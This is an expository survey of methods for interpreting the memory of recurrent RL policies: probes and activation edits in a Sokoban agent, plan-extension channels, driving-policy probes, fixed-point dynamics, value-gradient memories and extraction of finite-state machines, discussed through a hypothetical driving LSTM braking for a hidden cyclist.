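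Because "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always gave this answer would have misleadingly high accuracy. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged it over the five possible answers so that "never" counts for only a fifth.

They then edited the cell state in 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-built ones. In each level, one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the probe's "never" vector at the squares of the short route and the vector for the first push of the long route at the box's own square. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

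| What the probe reads | F1, one square | F1, 3 × 3 squares | Edit succeeds | Random edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.25 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 56% | 32% |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 73% | 31% |
| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 81% | 4% |

The memory probes score far higher than the baseline, so they decode information that the network has computed. Widening the input to 3 × 3 squares adds at most 0.07 to the memory probes' score but doubles the baseline's. The cells at each square therefore hold most of the plan for that square.

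The probes score the same on layers 1 and 3, but edits succeed in 56% of cases in layer 1 and 81% in layer 3. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an edit will affect behaviour. The later layers may correct some of the edits made in layer 1. About 30% of random edits also succeeded in the first two layers, probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it, so a success rate means little unless it is compared with that of random edits.

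In similar levels where the agent, rather than a box, had a choice of path, edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits. Bush and colleagues also made the agent play better. They built 200 levels in which pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them without extra time to wait, but it solved many when the team wrote a suitable step of the plan into its memory.

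Two further results link the decoded plan to the calculation. When the agent had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the plan improved while the agent stood still. The team also trained new probes on copies of the network saved every million steps early in training. Their scores rose over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from waiting. This resembles the comparison with an untrained network, but an agent early in training also moves more erratically, so its moves are harder to predict from any memory.

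### Where probes and sparse autoencoders fell short

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues compared several quantities that a plan might contain. It measured how well a probe could read each one and how often the agent acted as intended after an edit. The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives the team tried worked.

| Quantity | Probe F1 | Edit succeeds, average | Edit succeeds, best case |
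|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86% | 44% | 78% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

A probe could read the next box slightly better than it could read the agent's direction, but changing the next-box reading almost never changed which box the agent moved. The network may compute the next box as a by-product, or store it in several places.

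The low success rate for the agent's direction has a clearer explanation. Most of the agent's moves follow from where the boxes have to go, so the plan for the boxes overrides the edit. In a level with one box next to its target and two equally good paths to it, a single edit at the first step committed the agent to one path. This also explains why Bush and colleagues, who used levels in which only the agent's path was undecided, succeeded much more often. A success rate averaged over ordinary situations can therefore hide the effect of a representation that matters only in some of them.

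A linear probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle scored only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent this fact. But a linear probe can miss information that is stored nonlinearly, as in the small GRUs studied by Csordás and colleagues.

The team also tried a sparse autoencoder, which needs no list of quantities in advance. It is a network that learns to rebuild an activity vector from a large set of learned directions d_j, using only a few at a time:

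$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_j \text{ different from zero}$$

In principle, the autoencoder can separate facts that a memory stores in superposition. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on the 32 hidden values of each square, with k = 8, and found features for the next action. They then found that single channels (each channel is one of the 32 values, taken over the whole board) already contained these features, and that the autoencoder made them slightly harder to read. For "left", the best autoencoder feature had an F1 of 76%, against 85% for both a raw channel and a probe. For "up", it had 84%, against 92% for the other two.

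Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that probes and autoencoders were not enough to reverse-engineer the network. Their experiments had shown that the network held a plan and acted on it, but not how it built the plan or chose between alternatives.

### Channels that store future moves

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined each channel of the 2024 network. A revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The network's three layers have 96 channels of hidden values in total. In 30 of them, a strong value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in one direction. Another 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mainly mark targets, eight indicate the next action, and 21 have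 no clear meaning.

To test the labels, the researchers edited channels at 10,000 moments in the game to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 88% of cases for the channels that represent box and agent movements, and in about 99% for those that hold the next action. In another test, they removed older information from a group of channels by replacing their values with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. Replacing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while replacing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

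The kernels that connect the path channels extend a plan square by square. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The kernels that process the observation mark square 2 in a "push right" channel because of the box, and square 5 because of the target. Other kernels, which the team calls plan-extension kernels, then copy each mark to the next square, one forward from the box and another backward from the target. This marks squares 3 and 4 and completes the route. Weaker kernels add turns, so the plan tends to continue straight until something stops it.

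Walls and targets add negative values that stop the spread. If a route runs into a dead end, the same extension kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase its last part, which lets another route grow from an earlier junction. The team tested this at moments when part of a plan collapsed just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Forcing the negative value to be positive prevented the collapse in 85% of cases in the long-term channels (which hold moves more than about ten steps away) and in 49% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including a competition in which each direction suppresses the others on the same square. When the team removed the connections that produce this competition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed in the plan.

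The division into short-term and long-term channels also shows how a trained memory can store a move and delay its use until it is needed. Suppose one box has to cross a square to the right, and another has to cross the same square downward later. A long-term channel holds "down" from early on and keeps sending it to the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the receiving channel's input gate shut. Once the first box has passed, "right" fades, the gate opens and "down" enters the short-term channel. In the language model of Lakretz and colleagues, a cell's own output gate controlled when it released stored information, whereas here an active plan in one channel blocks another channel's input.

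The team also tested predictions from this account. If routes spread one square at a time, the agent should prefer the route that connects first, even if it is longer. The researchers started the memory with two half-built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one because its straight section arrived with a stronger value. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights of the recurrent kernels by 1.2 fixed this and raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. At a factor of 1.4 on another large board, however, the plan got stuck in a loop and the rest of the memory became chaotic.

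One result makes it harder to explain an LSTM through its cell state. When the team replaced the cell state carried over from the previous move with its average, the share of levels solved fell by 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by less than 3%, while doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The plan thus survives mainly because the network keeps rewriting it through the hidden state. The protected path that distinguishes an LSTM from a plain recurrent network plays a minor part. Bush and colleagues could still steer their agent by changing its cell state. These findings are compatible, since false content in one copy of a plan can change a network's behavior even if the network could work without that copy.

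Taufeeque and colleagues still do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent slightly sometimes changes which plan the agent adopts. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter in difficult levels. The detailed analysis covers only one trained network, although the team expects others of the same design to work the same way.

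### How much depends on the grid

The 256 memory cells in a driving LSTM like PufferDrive's form a plain list rather than a grid, so a cell's position doesn't indicate where an object is. If the memory stores a cyclist's location at all, it has to do so in the cells' values.

This makes probing harder. In Sokoban, every recorded board gives the one-square probe 64 training examples for its 160 weights. Reading the same five answers for 64 places from a list of 256 cells would take 81,920 weights, and each time step would provide only one memory vector for training them. Reverse engineering becomes harder still, because a standard LSTM shares no weights between places. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain an extension kernel once and know that it works the same way on every square, but even if a standard LSTM learned something similar, the mechanism might look different for every part of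 the road. Taufeeque and colleagues also caution that an LSTM without a grid may learn a different algorithm.

Sokoban itself also helps, because it has four directions and no chance events, and the future of a square depends mostly on its neighbours, which suits small kernels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in another game, Mini PacMan, but both cases still use a grid. Full visibility may matter even more for the memory. A network that sees the whole board can rebuild a lost plan, which may be why this one barely needs its forget gate. A driving agent that loses its memory of a cyclist hidden behind a van cannot rebuild it from the current view.

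*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* provides some evidence of planning under partial observability. It found structured, planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents with no built-in model of their world. According to the Kempner Institute at Harvard, the agents had to find and remember many food patches over hundreds or thousands of steps while avoiding predators. They saw only the part of the world near them, which makes the task closer to driving than Sokoban is. However, planning-like behaviour alone does not show how the memory stores the patches.

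### Probing driving policies

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to three driving networks built on recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One policy learned by imitating human drivers and takes the last five time steps as input. Another learned by reinforcement learning with PPO and takes only the current time step. The third network, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles from 11 time steps of input. None of the three is recurrent, so the study examines how driving networks process their input, not what they store in memory.

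The probes divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and predicted which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Further probes did the same for the car itself. As a control, the team trained equivalent probes on the raw input and reported the difference. For the reinforcement-learning policy, more training scenes had opposite effects on the two kinds of reading:

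| | 1,000 training scenes | 10,000 training scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate with other vehicles | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| F1 gain over raw input, other vehicles, 1 s ahead | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| F1 gain over raw input, other vehicles, 4 s ahead | 0.068 | −0.008 |
| F1 gain over raw input, the car itself, 4 s ahead | 0.157 | 0.277 |

The policy became a much better driver, but its internal activity lost its advantage over the raw input for predicting other vehicles four seconds ahead. Over the same range, it came to contain more information about the car's own future. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a policy with only one time step of input has too little context for long predictions and concentrates on the near future. Long predictions may also be of little use to it, because it can correct its course ten times per second. In the imitation policy, the F1 score for other vehicles stayed below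 0.10 even with 80,000 scenes, while the score for the car itself exceeded 0.50.

The team then examined the probes' predictions before collisions. For each square around the car, it compared the predicted probability that a vehicle was there with the average over whole episodes. In the imitation policy, the signal for the area close to the car became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

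This timing is worrying, but the selection of cases probably makes it look worse than it is. The analysis includes only collisions, so it leaves out dangers that the policy recognised early enough to avoid and keeps those in which recognition came late or did not help. Near misses would be a useful comparison. Some of the vehicles may also have turned toward the car without warning, and even an ideal predictor would have been late in those cases.

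Jeon and colleagues changed the internal representation of one nearby vehicle by adding the probe's directions for a chosen future position, averaged over several prediction times. They then read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some cases, the chosen position was in the car's path, to test whether the plan would avoid the other vehicle. In others, it corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. Among the corrections, it did so in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 cases, respectively.

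These results suggest that the networks use their predictions about other vehicles to form their own plans. But Jeon and colleagues scored the plan that a probe decoded, not how the car drove afterwards, so they did not test whether the plan affects the steering. Bush and colleagues had tested whether their agent acted on its plan by letting it finish the level. Jeon and colleagues also show examples of edits at randomly chosen positions, some of which left the plan unchanged, but they give no success rate for random edits. In Sokoban, random edits succeeded about 30% of the time for several kinds of edit, so the success rate of about 60% in the driving study is hard to judge without the same comparison.

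The results also depended on the kind of change. The imitation policy changed its planned route in 20 of 23 cases but planned to speed up in only 4 of 15, whereas the reinforcement-learning policy planned to speed up in 11 of 16. Sparse autoencoders offer another way to steer such networks. Jeon and colleagues mention *Words in Motion* (Tas and Wagner, 2025), which used them to separate factors inside motion-prediction networks and control the car's predicted movement.

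An edit to a network without recurrence affects only one decision. In an LSTM, a single edit could last for seconds, or the next observation could erase it. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step. In the 2024 study, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing after four steps on an almost empty board, the agent quickly switched from the imposed route to a simpler one. To test whether a driving LSTM keeps a hidden cyclist in memory, an engineer would have to write the cyclist into the memory once and make no further edits. If the car slowed down two seconds later with nothing new in view, the memory would have carried the information, unless the car had already begun to brake and the policy was responding to the car's low speed.

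## Explaining the memory by how it moves over time

Probes and cell readings examine the memory at one moment at a time. In Sokoban, the plan lasted because the network kept rewriting it, which a single snapshot could not show. Dynamical analysis uses the mathematics of changing systems to study this kind of process. A researcher treats the memory as a point in a high-dimensional space and works out where each update moves it. An LSTM's next state depends on both its cell state and its hidden state, so the point has 512 coordinates for the Tartu policy, which has 256 cells.

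### Fixed points and slow directions

If the policy receives the same view x of a parked van at every step, its memory h_t follows the same rule each time, h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x). A fixed point is a memory state that this rule leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the memory approaches from anywhere nearby. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the memory repeats. A saddle is a fixed point that the memory approaches from most directions but moves away from along one or a few, so a small difference near a saddle can determine which attractor the memory reaches.

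Close to a fixed point h*, the rule is almost linear. If Δh is the distance from h*, then

$$\Delta h_{t+1} \approx J\,\Delta h_t$$

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the effect of each coordinate on each coordinate's next value. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors, J only multiplies the distance by a number λ, the eigenvalue. A distance along such a direction falls to 37% of its size after τ = 1/|ln |λ|| steps.

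Take a memory with two coordinates and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of the two coordinates is multiplied by 0.98 at each step (τ is about 50 steps), and their difference is multiplied by 0.5 (τ is about 1.4 steps). Suppose that seeing a cyclist moves the memory to (0.8, 0.2). Five steps later it is at about (0.46, 0.44). The sum, which is the slow direction, has only gone from 1.0 to 0.90, and after two seconds at ten steps per second it is still 0.67. The sum therefore holds the sighting, and neither coordinate does so alone. Someone watching the coordinates separately would wrongly conclude that the first is losing information about the cyclist and the second is gaining it.

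The use of this analysis on trained networks goes back to Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They let a computer search for positions where the memory hardly moves. In the step-by-step form that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives, the search minimises

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2$$

which is zero at a fixed point and small at a "slow point". The search starts from many states that the network visits during its task.

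One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and had to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles between them. As Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the new attractor. The saddle acted as the threshold for changing a bit. Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses. It stored the two values as a position on a plane of slow points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that trained networks tend to have slow points instead of exact fixed points because training covers only a finite time, while a true fixed point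 would hold its value forever.

### From simple tasks to larger networks

Sussillo and Barak warned that their tasks were deliberately simple, but the method has since worked on LSTMs with a more natural task. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to judge whether a Yelp review was positive or negative. The activity of individual units looked hard to interpret, but about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a single curve. Words such as "great" pushed the memory toward one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" pushed it toward the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, far longer than the average review of 175 words.

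In a second study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, on each of three small tasks. The fixed points were arranged in much the same way across designs, although the activity traced different shapes. This lets researchers compare networks without matching individual cells, which helps because cell 17 in one training run has no counterpart in the next. But on a task that required a running total, the plain networks used one slow direction, while LSTMs and GRUs spread the total over many. There is therefore little reason to expect a driving LSTM to store each fact along a single direction.

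Agents in realistic surroundings have been harder to analyse. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) applied the method to recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning to find objects inside scanned buildings. The researchers could not classify the layout of the fixed points because the agents' memories had too many active dimensions. They could only count the directions with time constants above ten steps, which measures how much an agent could retain but not what. Sudden changes in what the agent saw also coincided with sudden changes in most parts of its memory, so the memory rarely had time to settle near a fixed point.

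The mathematical justification for the linear approximation is also open to question. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem to justify it. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1, and a direction that stores something for a long time nearly violates this condition. The same paper reports that this has caused little trouble in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, and that the linear approximation is not valid around slow points at all. Sussillo and Barak had argued that the approximation is useful there as long as the leftover drift is negligible over the duration of the task.

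### Closed loops in reinforcement-learning policies

All of these analyses hold the input fixed, but a policy's actions change its input. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, therefore treated the memory and the environment as one system. Some of their agents crossed random mazes of 10 × 10 squares and saw only the 3 × 3 squares around them. Others played Procgen games from 64 × 64 pixel images; a program generates the levels of these games. The agents used plain recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a newer recurrent design. The team trained them with either PPO or evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward those that score well.

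Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. After each episode it went back to the start but kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned. Within a few episodes, agents settled on a route. From then on, the memory traced a closed loop, returning to almost exactly the same state at the end of every episode.

To test whether the loops were stable, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, the second time with a tiny nudge to its state, and measured the distance δ between the two runs over K steps. They averaged the logarithm of the distance's growth from each step to the next. The intermediate distances cancel out of this average, which leaves

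$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\ln\frac{\delta_{\text{last}}}{\delta_{\text{first}}}$$

A negative value means the runs converge, and a positive value means they drift apart. For example, a distance that shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 over 1,000 steps gives a value of −0.0046. The values were mostly negative in trained networks and positive in random ones in all three combinations of network and environment for which the team shows the distribution (a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network in the game Jumper).

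For a driving policy that acts ten times per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Its memory could retain the effect of a nudge, or of seeing a cyclist, for several seconds and still have a negative value. In random networks, the sign also depends on the starting weights, since the effect of a nudge fades almost at once when the weights are very small.

The team also added larger random disturbances to the memory alone. The memory soon returned to its loop in the mazes and most of the games, but took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to enemies, projectiles and fish that move independently of the agent, and to the agent's need to react constantly. City traffic is more like these two games than like an empty maze.

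The loops also carried information about the route. Agents with similar routes had loops close together, and the correlation between route distance and loop distance ranged from 0.75 (a GRU in Jumper) to 0.95 (Mamba in mazes). An intervention on the maze GRU supports this. Starting with an empty memory, the agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on its route. When the researchers gave it a memory state from a settled loop, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept the directions most closely related to the route and randomised everything else, but it needed about 250 again when they randomised only those directions.

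### Would a driving LSTM do the same?

Li and colleagues call the loops universal, but their study includes neither an LSTM nor a driving task. Repeating the episodes can also produce loops by itself. Once the agent repeats its route, its observations repeat, and any memory that gradually forgets its starting point must repeat too. For example, suppose an untrained cell halves its content at each step and then adds an input that alternates between 1 and 0. The cell ends up alternating between about 1.33 and 0.67, wherever it starts. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for memories whose updates bring different states closer together.

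Li and colleagues still argue that the resets don't fully explain the loops. To test this, they started a trained GRU from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it the same recorded sequence of observations. Most runs settled into what they call ghost orbits, stable loops whose actions would not have led to those observations. Only a few clusters of loops produced the right actions and could have continued in the actual environment. This is good evidence that training shapes which loops work, but it doesn't show that a policy would develop loops without the repetition. They leave tasks without episodes as an open question, though they expect fixed points or chaotic movement there instead.

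There is little reason to expect loops in the Tartu policy's memory, because a car in a city seldom receives the same sequence of observations twice and the recurrent PPO described earlier clears the memory between episodes. A long red light would be a more natural test, since almost nothing changes in view and the memory should drift toward a fixed point. If the memory were still moving steadily after ten seconds, it might be tracking how long the car had waited.

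### Reading the memory as a value gradient

The requirements of good control might also explain how the memory moves. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) starts from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a result in optimal control theory. The principle pairs the state of a system with a second vector, the co-state, which is the gradient of the value function. Each entry measures how much the total future cost would rise if the corresponding part of the state were slightly larger. At each moment, the best action depends on the future only through the co-state.

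Suppose a car's only choice is its acceleration u, that accelerating or braking carries a penalty of ½u², and that each extra metre per second of speed adds λ to the expected future penalty. The best action minimises ½u² + λu, which gives u = −λ. On a clear road λ may be 0, and the car keeps its speed. Near the van λ may be 2, and the car brakes at 2 m/s². To act well, the policy needs only the part of its belief about the cyclist's position that affects λ.

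Leeftink and colleagues show that a recurrent network can reproduce the co-state exactly, under certain conditions, if its update has the form

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where A_t and b_t may depend on the observation and the action but not on the memory. Mamba-2 and several other recent designs fit this form, as do simplified versions of the LSTM and GRU called minLSTM and minGRU. The standard LSTM and GRU do not, because their gates depend on the previous hidden state.

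Fitting the form does not guarantee that training will produce a co-state, so the team added a loss that pushes the memory toward one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\big\lVert W h_t - \nabla_{y_t} V(y_t, h^{c}_{t-1})\big\rVert^2$$

V is the critic's estimate of future reward, y_t is the observation, h^c is the critic's own memory and W is a learned matrix. The loss can be applied to any recurrent policy, including an LSTM.

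They first tested it on a small oscillating system with two variables, only one of which the policy saw. They could compute the optimal co-state for this system, so they checked how well a linear model recovered it from each memory. For comparison, they also recovered it from the system's true state. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery, and the numbers in brackets give the difference from the score from the true state.

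| Memory | Fits the form | Trained on reward only | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| GRU | no | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| minGRU | yes | 0.885 (+0.024) | 0.915 (+0.055) |
| minLSTM | yes | 0.864 (+0.003) | 0.920 (+0.060) |
| LRU | yes | 0.865 (+0.008) | 0.867 (+0.033) |
| S6 | yes | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

When trained on reward alone, only S6, the type of memory used in Mamba, clearly exceeded what the true state allows, and the LSTM did worst. So an engineer has no reason to read an ordinary LSTM policy's memory as a value gradient. The improvement with the added loss is less surprising, because that loss trains the memory to make a very similar quantity linearly readable.

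Leeftink and colleagues then trained LSTM, GRU and S6 policies with PPO to control two simulated humanoid robots. The Berkeley humanoid had to follow speed commands over rough ground, and the Unitree H1 had to match a speed and a gait on flat ground. The added loss raised the average return of all three memories on both robots. On the H1, the LSTM gained the most and reached the highest return of all, while S6 improved only slightly. The loss also kept the GRU's training stable on the Berkeley humanoid. The loss therefore helped control, but the team did not check what the humanoid policies' memories contained.

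The choice of target would matter for a driving agent because the loss uses the gradient with respect to the observation, which has no entry for a cyclist the sensors cannot detect. The gradient could reflect the hidden cyclist only indirectly, for instance as a larger penalty on the car's own speed.

### From the whole memory to six neurons

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) traced one mechanism from the movement of the memory to individual neurons. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. Their simplest model had two states. One almost always produced output 1, the other almost always produced output 3, and the chance of switching was 5% per step. The team trained plain recurrent networks without gates to turn random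 noise into sequences with the same statistics as the model's outputs.

Torre and colleagues found only one fixed point, whereas the three-bit memory of Sussillo and Barak would suggest an attractor for each hidden state. The network returned to this point whenever the noise stopped. With noise, the memory circled along an orbit with two slow regions, one for each output. It stayed in a slow region until the noise carried it into a neighbouring "kick-zone", and then moved quickly and almost predictably to the other region. A search for fixed points alone would have missed both states that the network had learned to imitate.

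The team traced the switches to six of the network's 150 neurons, three for each direction. These neurons are silent when their summed input is negative. In the slow regions the sum is far below zero, but in the kick-zone it is close enough to zero for a little noise to turn them on. The neurons in each trio excite one another and inhibit the other trio. Two larger groups, totaling about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise and drive the trios.

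Silencing a trio, or removing the noise that reached it through its larger group, kept the memory in its current region. Doubling either one made the memory overshoot the other region. The same manipulation of neurons outside these groups left the switching intact, so the effect was specific to the groups. This explanation is more complete than any available for a driving policy, but the network had no gates, took no actions and received only noise. In an LSTM, the gates could also affect when a switch happens, and the inputs would carry information.

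### Applying the analysis to one braking decision

Suppose a car with an LSTM policy brakes beside a van, and an investigator has the complete log. The investigator could replay the log with small changes to the memory at different moments to find out when the decision was settled. If changes made 1.2 seconds before the braking often prevented it, but changes made 0.8 seconds before never did, the memory passed the point of no return between those two times, as the network of Torre and colleagues did when it left a kick-zone.

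The analysis could also rule out explanations. Suppose the car last saw a cyclist two seconds, or 20 steps, before it braked. If every direction in the memory had a time constant of three steps or less, at most about 0.1% of the sighting would remain by then, and the investigator would have to look for another cause. Since the scene changes at every step, this calculation should multiply the Jacobians along the recorded drive rather than use a single fixed point.

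Even if a slow direction lasted long enough, the investigator would still need probes and edits to find out what it represented. Dividing the memory's path into the discrete states of a finite-state machine would make it easier to follow, but the investigator would also have to work out what each state represented. A value gradient wouldn't identify what the memory held either, because a hidden cyclist, a sharp bend and a wet road can all reduce the value of driving fast by the same amount, and the car would brake in the same way for each.

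## Turning the memory into a finite-state machine

If a policy's memory mostly records a few distinct facts, a short list of states might describe it better than hundreds of continuous numbers. A Moore machine is a standard form for such a list. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of possible observations. One function, δ, determines the next state, and another, π, assigns an action to each state:

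$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

For the cyclist behind the van, three states are enough:

| Current state | Action | Next state if the road is empty | Next state if only a van is in view | Next state if a cyclist is in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | keep speed | clear road | clear road | cyclist visible |
| Cyclist visible | leave room | clear road | cyclist hidden | cyclist visible |
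| Cyclist hidden | slow down | clear road | cyclist hidden | cyclist visible |

Only the van column involves memory, because the same view leads to "clear road" or "cyclist hidden" depending on the current state. An engineer can also tell from the table whether a policy does not need a memory (the next state is the same within every column) or ignores its observations (the next state is the same within every row).

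### From a trained policy to a table

Koul, Greydanus and Fern developed a way to extract such tables from trained policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Their main tool is the quantised bottleneck. An encoder E compresses a vector into B numbers, a rounding step sets each number to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder D rebuilds the original vector as closely as it can:

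$$b(x) = D\big(\text{round}(E(x))\big)$$

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), which adapted the method for formal verification, gives the number of possible codes as 3^B for B units. With 64 units, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible codes, but a policy visits only a tiny fraction of them.

Rounding is awkward for training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. They also replace the encoder's final tanh with

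$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat around zero. An input of 0.3 gives about 0.08, whereas tanh would give 0.29, so the encoder can produce the value 0 more easily.

The team first ran the trained policy and recorded its memory and the features it computed from each observation. For Atari games, the team added random actions to some of this play to get more varied data. It then trained one bottleneck on the memory vectors and another on the observation features, and inserted both into the policy, so that the memory passed through a rounded code at every time step. Where the score dropped, the team fine-tuned the network to match the original policy's action probabilities. Finally, it ran the modified policy, treated each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct observation code as an observation, and listed all the transitions.

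The resulting table usually has more states than necessary, so a step called minimisation shrinks it. Suppose the table has one state for "cyclist hidden for one second" and another for "cyclist hidden for two seconds". If both have the same action and lead to equivalent states after every observation, one state can replace them. A standard algorithm finds states that can be merged, and the team also merged observations that always have the same effect.

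### What the machines revealed

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with known answers. For example, they trained GRUs by imitation to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones according to seven rules. One rule accepts only strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which requires four states. With a 16-unit bottleneck, the table had 316 states, and minimisation reduced them to the correct four. With an 8-unit bottleneck, the network made errors on 4% of strings and 115 states remained after minimisation, so small quantisation errors can make a simple memory look complicated.

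The team then extracted finite-state machines from policies trained by reinforcement learning on six Atari games. Each policy had a GRU memory with 32 units. The table below gives the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest of the best if several tied.

| Game | Score of the original policy | Score of the machine | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
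| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation, so their actions don't depend on the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up, which is easy to see from its play. The Bowling policy goes through an opening series of actions and then repeats a loop, which is harder to notice. In the Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next state, so the machine doesn't need memory. The other three machines use both memory and observations.

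In Breakout and Space Invaders, the machines lost points because the bottlenecks reproduced some rare situations badly. For instance, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue, but the quantised policy failed to press it and the game timed out. A hidden cyclist is probably just as rare in recorded driving, so a machine could lose the state an engineer is looking for and still drive well most of the time.

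### When minimisation merges too much

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) object in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation merges states with different meanings. In their minimal machines for Pong and Bowling, frames from very different moments of play lead to the same state. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions, but not necessarily what its states mean to a person.

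Minimisation can create decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it ran through a fixed sequence. Its minimal version had 19 states, all of them decision points.

This happens because most combinations of state and observation never occur. The Boxing table has about 1.6 million cells, and a policy that always runs through the same sequence fills very few of them. The algorithm can merge two states as long as their filled cells don't conflict. After a merge, the state alone no longer determines which part of the sequence comes next, so the machine has to use observations as well.

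The same effect casts doubt on the Pong finding. The game was deterministic, and the machine had almost as many observations as states (372 and 373), so most observations probably occurred at only one point in the sequence. A table that maps each observation directly to an action will then fit the recorded play whether or not the policy used its memory.

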